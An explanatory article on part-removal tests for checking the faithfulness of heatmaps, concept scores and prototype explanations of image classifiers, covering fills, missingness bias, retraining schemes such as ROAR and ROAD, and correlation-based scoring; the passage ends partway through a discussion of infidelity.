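# Part-removal tests of explanations for image classifiers

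## What does a part-removal test ask of an explanation?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number, called a class score or logit, for each category it has learned. A last step turns the scores into probabilities, but part-removal tests mostly use the class score because a category's probability also changes when another category's score does.

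These numbers don't show why the classifier chose "cardinal" over "tanager". Researchers have therefore developed methods that attach an explanation to each prediction, and a part-removal test checks such an explanation. The tester removes a part of the pictured object from the image, where a part is a region with an everyday name, such as a beak, a wheel or a tail. The tester then checks whether the class score and the explanation respond as they should if the explanation were right. The test is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model uses. A faithful explanation may look odd to a person. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a classifier may rely on the background or on the absence of something.

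Researchers have applied the test to three kinds of explanation. One is the heatmap, or attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to the class score. Some methods compute it from the gradient, the rate at which the class score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others pass the score backwards through the network and divide it among the pixels. The beak's part importance is the sum of the numbers inside its outline. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a test set of computer-generated birds, calculates part importance this way.

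Concept scores come from models with built-in explanations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts how strongly each named property, such as "has a red wing", is present, and then predicts the class from those scores.

A prototype model stores patches from training images, called prototypes. It compares patches of a new image with these prototypes and gives the matches as its explanation, for example that a wing in the new image looks like a wing from a known cardinal. ProtoPNet, which later prototype models build on, works this way.

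### Two test designs

Both designs start from the removal effect, the class score on the original image minus the class score on the same image without the part. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it as

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

where x is the image, q the thing removed, c the class that the model picked for the intact image, and z_c the score of that class. A positive value means that q supported the prediction. The predicted label need not change: a score that falls from 9 to 6 still wins if the runner-up stands at 4. The value can also be negative. The occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper that introduced a popular heatmap method, include regions where covering the image raises the score for "tiger cat", perhaps because those regions held evidence for some other class.

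In a comparison test, the tester computes the explanation once, on the intact image, and reads off the importance of each part. The tester then removes the parts one at a time, records the removal effects and checks whether the importances agree with them.

In a recomputation test, the tester runs the explanation method again on the image without the part. The explanation response is how much the explanation changes. For example, if the model relied on a bird's red wing, a heatmap should no longer mark that area as important after the wing is removed. The concept score for "has a red wing" and the similarity to a wing prototype should both fall.

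An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran both on the same classifiers, using 200 test photographs from CUB, a standard collection of bird images. Their comparison test measured the rank correlation between the parts' claimed contributions and their removal effects. This correlation is 1 when the two lists have the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and 0 when there is no relation. For five existing part- and prototype-based models, it was between 0.11 and 0.34. In the recomputation test on the same five models, the evidence for a part was still 62 to 108% of its original value after the part's pixels were removed.

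Those models did poorly on both counts, but a sixth, SOP, did poorly on only one. SOP processes groups of image features separately, and its evidence for a region mostly disappeared when the region was removed, as it should, with only about 12 to 20% remaining. But the size of that evidence on the intact image barely predicted how far the class score would fall (rank correlation 0.04). Tomczyk and colleagues also built their own model, which reached 0.94 on the comparison test and kept 6 to 19% of its evidence. It did well largely because it computes each part's contribution from that part's pixels alone, then adds up these contributions along with terms for pairs of parts.

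### A bird with three parts

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "cardinal" by adding 3.0 for the beak, 1.5 for the wing and nothing for the tail. The class score for an intact bird is 4.5. A heatmap of the same prediction assigns 30% of the importance to the beak, 20% to the wing and 50% to the tail.

| Part removed | Class score left | Removal effect | Share of the score | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
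| Beak | 1.5 | 3.0 | 67% | 30% |
| Wing | 3.0 | 1.5 | 33% | 20% |
| Tail | 4.5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The heatmap correctly ranks the beak above the wing, but it ranks the tail first even though the tail has the least effect on the score. With only three parts, that one mistake lowers the rank correlation to −0.5. In units of the class score, the heatmap assigns 1.35 to the beak, where the model added 3.0, 0.9 to the wing, where it added 1.5, and 2.25 to the tail, where it added nothing.

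These three wrong numbers still sum to 4.5, so the heatmap satisfies a condition that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists as completeness. This condition requires the importances to add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on some reference input, here a bird with no parts and a score of zero. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the parts, so only a test that handles the parts separately will reveal the error in the tail's importance.

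Whether a recomputation test on the same bird exposes the fault depends on which part the tester removes. Suppose the heatmap method redistributes the removed part's importance over the remaining parts in their original proportions. Without the beak, the map shows 29% on the wing and 71% on the tail. The beak's importance has dropped to zero and the class score has also dropped, so the explanation seems to match the model. Without the tail, the map shows 60% on the beak and 40% on the wing. Half of the importance has moved although the class score is still 4.5, which reveals the fault. A tester who removed only parts that affect the class score would have missed it.

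Percentages can also mislead. A correct map of this bird would give 67% to the beak, 33% to the wing and 0% to the rest. After the beak is removed, the map would give 100% to the wing, which makes the wing look three times as important, although it still adds 1.5 to the class score. If the map used units of the class score instead, only the beak's entry would change.

The arithmetic is this simple because the imaginary classifier treats each part separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison test assumes a similarly simplified model, and that a real network may not fit it. When parts act jointly, removing them one at a time can misrepresent what each contributes.

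### Reading the four outcomes

When a tester records both the class score and the recomputed explanation, each removal ends in one of four ways.

| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Class score changes** | The explanation follows the model, provided that the removed part is what lost importance | The explanation misses something the model used, or its credit for the part comes from elsewhere in the image |
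| **Class score stays the same** | The explanation credited a part that the model ignores, or it is unstable | The part is irrelevant and the explanation agrees, provided that it gave the part little importance to begin with |

The provisos matter because an explanation method that returned the same picture for every input would always land in the right-hand column, and would look correct for irrelevant parts. The tester therefore has to check the part's importance on the intact image. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) builds this check into its rule that perturbing a feature with near-zero importance should not meaningfully change the prediction or the explanation.

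"Changes" is also a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Hesse and colleagues count a part as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%. Wang and Lu analyze only the cues whose removal effect exceeds a threshold.

Even with a sensible threshold, a mismatch alone does not show what caused it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of the altered image from faults in the model and faults in the explanation. An image of a bird with a grey patch in place of its beak is unlike anything in the training data, and this distribution shift alone can change the class score. An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because two parts may carry the same evidence, so that the model can do without either one. The table's entries are therefore tentative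 diagnoses that further checks can confirm or overturn.

### What "sensitivity" means

Papers on explanations use "sensitivity" for several properties, and a high value is desirable for some and a defect for others.

One meaning is instability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

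max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the explanation for input x. Max-sensitivity should be low, because noise too faint for a viewer to notice should not change the heatmap much. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) traces this requirement to 2018 work by David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, says explanations should stay stable as long as the model's output stays similar. If the noise changes the output substantially, a changed explanation may be correct. Low max-sensitivity alone is also little evidence that an explanation is good because, as Yeh and colleagues note, a constant explanation minimises it.

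In Sundararajan and colleagues the same word names an axiom with two parts. Part (a) concerns an input and a reference input that differ in a single feature. If the model's outputs differ, that feature must receive some credit. Part (b) requires zero credit for any feature on which the model's function does not depend. Gradients break part (a), as a function of one variable shows:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

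ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the only variable in the model gets no credit for the change. The cardinal's heatmap has the opposite problem. It gives the beak and the wing some credit, which is all part (a) requires, but it violates part (b) by also giving credit to the tail.

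In part-removal tests, "sensitivity" can also mean how the explanation responds when a whole part disappears. If the model relied on the part, the tester hopes for a large response. This is compatible with wanting the explanation to stay stable under faint noise, which leaves a cardinal's beak visible to the classifier. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing an explanation by averaging it over nearby inputs could lower its max-sensitivity while improving its match with the model's response to larger changes. "Explanation response" is a safer name than "sensitivity" for the response to part removal, especially since Samek and colleagues use "sensitivity heatmap" for a map made from gradients.

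### From grey squares to beaks

Hiding part of an image began as a way to study classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network locates the object or merely uses its surroundings by sliding a grey square across the image and recording the output at each position. When the square covered a pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering, but covering the wheel changed the output more. This was an early sign that the parts of an image that most strongly activate a network's features can differ from the parts its classification depends on.

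Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, used removal to check explanations. They tested their new heatmap method, which passes the class score backwards through the network, on handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white. Their procedure, pixel flipping, turns black pixels white and white pixels black. When they flipped the pixels with the highest importance first, the prediction for the true digit fell fast, and a 3 could turn into an 8. The prediction fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels closest to zero importance.

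A pixel in a photograph has no natural opposite, so Samek and colleagues overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They followed the order given by the heatmap until they had replaced 15.7% of the image, and used a random order as a baseline. The backward-passing method of Bach's group beat the random order on all three image collections in the study. Gradient heatmaps did worse than the random order on one collection, whose images differed from those the classifier had been trained on.

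Squares and single pixels rarely match anything people have a word for. Zeiler and Fergus came close to removing parts when they masked the eyes and noses of five dogs and compared the effect on the network's internal features with the effect of masking random regions. Hesse and colleagues later built the whole test around parts, reasoning that people think about a bird in terms of its beak and wings. A computer draws their birds, so they can remove the beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail by redrawing the scene without it.

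## How is a part removed, and can the removal itself mislead?

Most image classifiers need a full grid of pixels, so a tester who removes a beak has to replace it with something, called a fill. The edited image therefore lacks the beak and contains the fill. The removal effect reflects both changes, although only the loss of the beak is relevant to whether the explanation was right.

The tester also has to decide which pixels to replace. Testers usually use a mask, which marks every pixel belonging to the part. Segmentation networks can produce masks of whole objects, and Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used such a network to outline birds. Masks of parts are harder to get. The annotators of CUB, the collection of bird photographs, marked each beak with a single point, called a keypoint. A tester who has only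 the keypoint must draw a disc or box around it, which may include some of the face or miss the tip of the beak.

### Five ways to remove a part

The simplest fill is a constant colour, usually black or the average colour of the training images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers favour black because they assume inputs near zero are neutral, but that the choice is still arbitrary when only part of the image turns black. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Inpainting uses a generative network trained to fill gaps with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, which was trained on the same image collection as their classifier and took 0.2 seconds per image.

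Hesse and colleagues remove a part, such as the beak, from their artificial birds by rendering the scene again without it. This leaves no patch or seam, because the renderer draws whatever was behind the beak. But a bird without a beak can still be unlike the images a classifier was trained on, so they also trained their models on birds with missing parts.

Vision transformers let researchers remove part of an image without filling the gap. The network cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the region they wanted to remove and left the others with their original positions. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the pixel grid, have no equivalent way to delete a region.

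Token dropping is coarse, however. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into only 196 squares, one per token, so a small bird's beak may share a token with its eye. When a region did not line up with the squares, Jain and colleagues dropped every token it touched, which removed slightly more than the region itself.

| Method | What the tester needs | What stays or appears |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | A mask, or a keypoint and a radius | A flat patch in the shape of the mask |
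| Blur | The same, and a blur width | The part's colours and rough form |
| Inpainting | A mask and a generative model suited to the images | Plausible new content, possibly another beak |
| Rendering again | The renderer and the description of the scene | An animal that lacks a part it normally has |
| Dropping tokens | A mask and a vision transformer | A gap with square edges, which can take in neighbouring parts |

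### What the fill leaves behind

A part can stay recognisable after it has been replaced. Agarwal and Nguyen outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, replaced everything inside the outline and gave the edited images to Inception-v3, a standard classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

| Fill inside the bird's outline | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 92.3% |
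| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The classifier still recognised more than a quarter of the blurred birds. Even blurring an entire image often left evidence of the target class. Across 2,000 images, the average probability of that class was 0.32, compared with about 0.001 for guessing. A part-removal test that used blur could therefore show a small effect for a part the classifier was still using.

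These percentages don't rank the fills from worst to best, though. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the intact background, since a shoreline narrows down the possible birds. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it left the bird's shape visible, and a block of noise may disrupt the classifier in ways unrelated to the missing bird.

The fill can also add evidence for a class. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green patch, which a classifier may treat as grass, raising the probability of classes often photographed on grass, such as "giraffe". If a tester covers a giraffe's head with green, the patch can offset some of the evidence lost with the head, so the measured effect of the removal is too small. On a picture of another animal, the same patch could lower the probability of the right class just by raising the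 probability of "giraffe".

Dabkowski and Gal say that every method of removal adds some evidence. When they trained a network to produce masks, they blurred the removed region half of the time and filled it with a random colour and noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to one fill. A tester can similarly remove the same part with several different fills and check whether the removal effect stays about the same.

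Lastly, the outline of the removed region can reveal what was in it. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. Painting the object grey removes all of its pixels, but the classifier can still answer from the position of the grey patch. Similarly, a long, thin grey patch on the front of a bird's head shows that the bird had a long bill.

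Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask alone can reveal about an image's class. They computed heatmaps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and marked the most important pixels of each image as ones and the rest as zeros. A network trained only on these black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full images. Masks of parts are cruder than these pixel-by-pixel masks, so they probably reveal less. The network was also trained on masks, whereas an ordinary classifier isn't trained to use the shape of a grey patch. The leak of class information through the mask is therefore most serious when researchers retrain the classifier on edited images.

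### Can an inpainter paint the part back?

Inpainting avoids the flat patch and its outline, but it may restore what the tester meant to remove. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a small square covers part of a freight car, and the inpainter completes the car. They note that the classifier's probability often drops less after inpainting than after greying out, and they attribute this to the more realistic image. The probability may also drop less because the inpainter has restored the covered part, which would be a problem for a part-removal test.

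They saw something similar when they kept the bird in 50 photographs and had the inpainter fill in the background. The new backgrounds contained feathers and beaks. When they instead kept the real background and had the inpainter replace the bird, it produced a believable scene without a bird.

In both cases the inpainter continued what surrounded the hole. A missing beak is surrounded by a bird's head, so removing a beak resembles the freight-car example more than the removal of a whole bird, and the 8.9% in the table is little reassurance. A tester who finds a small removal effect after inpainting should first check the edited images for a new beak. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, object more generally that testers lose precise control over the edit when they use a generative fill.

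### Distribution shift

Even a fill that hides the part completely and resembles no other class still causes distribution shift, because the classifier never saw such images in training. The freight car example suggests how large the effect can be. The classifier gave the intact image a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered the background and left the car visible. A tester might conclude from these numbers that the background mattered far more than the car, which is possible, but Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the last drop to the unnatural masking.

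Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task remained, so lost information alone could not explain the first network's drop in accuracy.

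Jain and colleagues studied the same problem with larger patches and named it missingness bias. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer. They removed the squares in random order, from most to least salient, and from least to most salient.

As the black squares accumulated, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look more like the masking pattern than like anything in the photographs. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original object. The transformer kept its original prediction far longer, and when its prediction did change, the new class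 was usually related to the old one.

Part of this difference comes from the type of network. A transformer that received blacked-out squares was also much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel left the ResNet about as biased as black did. Blur reduced the bias but left information behind.

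Jain and colleagues took heatmaps from LIME, a method that hides random regions of an image many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting class scores. They then removed the regions that each heatmap ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. On the ResNet, a heatmap made for that network did about as well as one made for another network or a random one, so a removal test could not have distinguished a good explanation from a random one. On the transformer, the network's own heatmap clearly did best.

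We can be less certain how far this applies to removing a single part. Most of these experiments scattered many small squares over the image, which makes it look like a crossword, while a missing beak leaves one hole. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares, although irregular regions that followed the image's contours still caused a good deal of it. In their closest test to removing a named thing, they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the model still predicted the same other objects. The transformer's predictions changed less than the ResNet's, so a single object-shaped hole can also disturb predictions about the rest of the scene.

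Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, and the model never learned from data how to treat the fill. Its response to the fill depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Hooker and colleagues had a different worry, that a tester cannot tell whether a drop comes from the lost information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model the cause is not ambiguous, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed as a result.

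One example is a model that judges whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a special "mask" symbol and subtracts the new output from the old one. If the symbol never occurred in training, the new output is close to arbitrary. The same could happen with images. Two networks might agree on every photograph of a cardinal but respond differently when a grey square covers its beak, so the measured effect of removing the beak would differ between them.

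In that study, Hase and colleagues trained two language models, ten times each, on two text datasets and deleted 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random in five different ways. The deletion method alone could change the accuracy loss by more than 10 percentage points. They also trained models on extra copies of the texts with most words missing. These models kept up to 22.9 points more accuracy when words were deleted, and lost only 0.7 points on average on intact texts. This is indirect evidence for image classifiers, but it agrees with Hooker and colleagues' result on missing pixels.

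Later work has mostly confirmed the contrast between the two kinds of network. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes, but that transformers classified correctly when the masked tokens were discarded. It describes token dropping as free of missingness bias, but these examples can't establish that. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so a network could in principle infer the shape of the removed region.

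### Correcting the scores afterwards

A remedy from 2026 leaves both the classifier and the fill alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, start from a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". After they blacked out irrelevant regions, the prediction became "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

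bias = D_KL(class frequencies on masked images ‖ class frequencies on intact images)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model labels 50% of the scans "healthy" when they are intact and 90% after masking. The bias is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because the measure depends only on totals, it can be zero even when many individual predictions change, as long as the changes cancel out.

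Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, replaces the vector of class scores z with Wz + b. Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector b, to make the corrected scores for a masked image favour the class that the model predicted for the intact image. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image that is masked. On medical data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the network's architecture did, and heatmaps made with the corrected model scored better on one standard test.

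MCal's training target is a problem for part-removal tests because MCal learns to restore the original prediction whether the masked patches were irrelevant or held the decisive evidence. If a tester removes the tumor and the score for "tumor" falls, as it should, the correction may push the score back up and hide a real removal effect. This may matter little on average over random masks, but the correction is least reliable when a tester deliberately removes the most important part.

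Sridhar and colleagues also give a reason for caution about built-in support for missing inputs, the principle behind token dropping. On two tabular medical datasets, a model became more biased when they used its built-in handling of missing values.

### Retraining on edited images

If the trouble is that the classifier has never seen the fill, one answer is to train a classifier that has. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

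1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest importance, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images, and repeat for other percentages.

Removing the parts that a good heatmap marks as important should cause a large loss of accuracy, because the classifier needs the information in them. The new network was trained on images containing the fill, so unfamiliarity with the fill should no longer explain the loss.

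Hooker and colleagues tested retraining on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing features from the top of this ranking, so the worst possible explanation looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

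They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. Three common kinds of heatmap did no better than removing pixels at random, and often did worse. These included the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. All three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did much better than random.

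A drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the one the heatmap explained. Suppose a classifier recognises cardinals only by the beak, and a heatmap correctly marks the beak. ROAR removes the beak from every picture, and the new network learns to recognise cardinals by their crest. Accuracy hardly changes, so the correct heatmap scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both that the model is different and that redundant features can keep accuracy high. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original model, and that removing different percentages of the pixels can reveal redundancy, because accuracy may fall suddenly once every copy of the information is gone.

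ROAR also gives one result for a whole collection of heatmaps, so it cannot check the explanation for a single bird image. It also takes a lot of computation. The study needed 540 edited datasets and trained five networks for each condition. Jain and colleagues reduced the computation by training one network with half of each image's patches removed at random. On a ResNet trained this way, removal tests again distinguished good heatmaps from random ones. A transformer with dropped tokens behaved almost the same with or without the extra training, so the tester could keep the original model.

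### Filling the hole from its neighbours

Rong and colleagues doubted that ROAR had removed the main source of error, because a retrained network can learn to read the shape of the mask. They separated the information in an edited image into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the edited image, C is the class, M is the mask, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can become. The first term on the right is the information in the edited image once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last is the information the mask would add beyond what is in the edited image.

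With a flat grey fill, the edited image already shows where the mask was. Rong and colleagues checked this by training a small network to pick out the filled pixels, which it did almost without error. The last term is therefore zero and can't offset the second, so the leak counts in full.

Noisy linear imputation makes the filled-in pixels harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four at its corners. If the edge neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values depend on one another, so a computer solves all the equations together. The method then adds a little random noise to make the filled-in values less regular.

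With this fill, retraining made much less difference. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods with and without retraining, removing the most important pixels first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the new fill. When they removed the least important pixels first, the correlation was 0.09 with the fixed colour and 0.94 with the new fill. They concluded that testers could skip the retraining and named the procedure ROAD, for "remove and debias". Without retraining, the tester could keep the original model, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

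ROAD suits scattered pixels better than whole parts. A lone missing pixel has real neighbours on all sides, but a pixel in the middle of a missing beak has none, so the equations spread the colours at the edge smoothly across the hole. The result would look like a beak-shaped smear, and an observer might again be able to find its outline. Rong and colleagues tested how hard their fill was to detect on randomly chosen pixels, so their results are weak evidence about holes of this kind.

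Cai and colleagues raise a different objection. Many heatmaps measure importance relative to a reference input, such as a black image, so a tester who fills the removed part with something else is no longer testing what the heatmap measured. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD scores, which is a reason not to treat a better score as proof of a more faithful map.

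### How retraining can penalise a correct heatmap

ROAR had ranked well-founded methods below chance, and Cai and colleagues trace much of the problem to negative importances. ROAR removes the regions with the highest values first, so regions that counted against the class stay in the image and can reveal the class.

Suppose cardinals and tanagers both have red wings, and the classifier treats a red wing mainly as evidence for "tanager". The heatmaps give the wing high importance in pictures of tanagers, where ROAR removes it, and negative importance in pictures of cardinals, where ROAR leaves it in. Among these two species, every red wing left in the edited training set belongs to a cardinal. The new network can learn this rule and recognise cardinals more easily, even though the heatmaps were right. Cai and colleagues prove that when two classes share a feature in this way, the edit makes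 the feature more informative about the class it had indicated less strongly.

A correct heatmap can contain such negative values even for a feature that raises the class score. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "cardinal" and "tanager", and without the wing their scores are 3 and 1, which gives "cardinal" a probability of 88%. The wing adds 1 to the "cardinal" score and 3 to the "tanager" score, so both become 4 and the probability of "cardinal" drops to 50%. The wing should therefore have a positive value in a heatmap of the "cardinal" score and a negative value in a heatmap of its probability.

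One remedy is to ignore the sign and remove the regions with the largest absolute values first. Another is to keep the regions with the highest positive importance and retrain on those, in which case high accuracy is evidence for the heatmap. In a March 2026 presentation, Cai and colleagues compared ROAR and these two schemes with random removal. ROAR's retrained network was 1.8% more accurate than one trained on randomly edited images, which made the heatmap look useless. Removing by absolute value left accuracy 6.06% below the random baseline, and keeping the top regions left it 22.63% above, so both new schemes showed the same kind of heatmap to be clearly better than chance.

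To stay closer to the original model, Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. This was about 100 times faster than full retraining when they used a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time. Because the features don't change, the network is less able to compensate for a missing beak by learning to detect the crest.

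The case for these schemes has two weaknesses. First, keeping the most important pixels also keeps their outline, and Rong and colleagues had shown that a network can learn a great deal from outlines alone, so some of the 22.63% could come from the mask's shape. Second, Cai and colleagues also support their schemes by noting that integrated gradients ranks first on three small datasets, as its theory leads them to expect. But on a transformer trained on ImageNet it did no better than random, and they blamed the heatmap method for that result. They offer plausible reasons, such as contributions that cancel along the path from the reference image, but agreement with theory is weak support for a test if any disagreement is blamed on the heatmap method.

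### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, take a different approach to the fill. AIM stands for Adversarial Information Masking, and it relies on adversarial examples, images with small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. The method first makes an adversarial copy of the whole image. Starting from a slightly altered version, it repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Hsieh and colleagues set that distance so that accuracy on the complete adversarial copy falls to about chance. The tester then copies only the selected region into the original image:

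x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × x_adv

M is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and x_adv is the adversarial copy. This method requires no grey patch, retraining or inpainter.

Hsieh and colleagues also test the fill itself, using a heatmap that ranks pixels at random. Removing its "most important" pixels first should lower accuracy as much as removing its "least important" pixels first, so any gap would have to come from the removal method. They report that this gap was generally closer to zero with AIM than with zero-valued fills or a version of ROAD's interpolation.

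Hsieh and colleagues also checked how well the two orders of removal agreed on which heatmap methods were best. AIM gave the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings, but most of those involved sound or brain recordings. On images, AIM led in five of nine settings and interpolation led in the other four. They caution that consistent rankings can still be biased, and that their experiments do not adequately cover transformers.

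A more basic problem for a part-removal test is that AIM doesn't remove the part. A person looking at the edited image may still see the beak, but its pixels now carry a pattern designed to mislead the classifier, the kind of artefact that Dabkowski and Gal had tried to keep out of their masks. The drop in the class score measures how easily an attack on the beak can upset the classifier. That may correlate with how much the classifier relied on the beak, but an attack on an irrelevant tail could also lower the score, because the method would choose the tail's pixels to mislead the classifier too.

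## How is the response scored, and what must it be compared with?

After editing the image, the tester runs the classifier again and has to turn what happened into a number. For one part of one image, the usual number is the removal effect, the fall in the class score. Over many images, the tester can also count how often the predicted class changes:

flip rate = images whose predicted class changes ÷ images tested

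The flip rate is easy to understand but coarse, because it depends on how far the predicted class led the runner-up as well as on how much the part mattered.

Neither number involves the explanation. To check a heatmap, the tester compares the removal effects with the part importances, most simply through a correlation:

r = corr(A_q, Δ_q) over the parts q

A_q is the importance of part q and Δ_q is its removal effect. The earlier examples use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values, while Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves. For the imaginary cardinal's faulty heatmap, Spearman's correlation was −0.5. Pearson's, calculated from importances of 1.35, 0.9 and 2.25 and removal effects of 3.0, 1.5 and 0, is −0.65. With three parts and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so one image provides little evidence and testers average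 over many.

### Removing several parts at once

A heatmap can be right about single parts and wrong about combinations. *Sensitivity-n*, a condition from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), covers both. It holds if, for every set S of n features,

sum of A_i over S = z_c(x) − z_c(x without S)

This is called completeness when n is the total number of features. The cardinal's heatmap passes at n = 3, because its importances add up to 4.5. It fails at n = 2, because the wing and tail have a combined importance of 3.15, but removing both lowers the class score by only 1.5.

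The 2017 study proved that none of the five heatmap methods it compared satisfies the condition for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe how features act jointly. It therefore measured how nearly each method satisfied the condition. For each n, it removed 100 random sets of n features and calculated Pearson's correlation between each set's summed importances and the resulting fall in the score. One method, Occlusion-1, defines a feature's importance as the effect of removing that feature alone, so its correlation is perfect at n = 1, but it declined steadily as n grew. A test that removes one part at a time thus favours heatmaps made the same way, especially if both use the same fill.

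Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with an average squared error, which they call infidelity:

INFD = E[(I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

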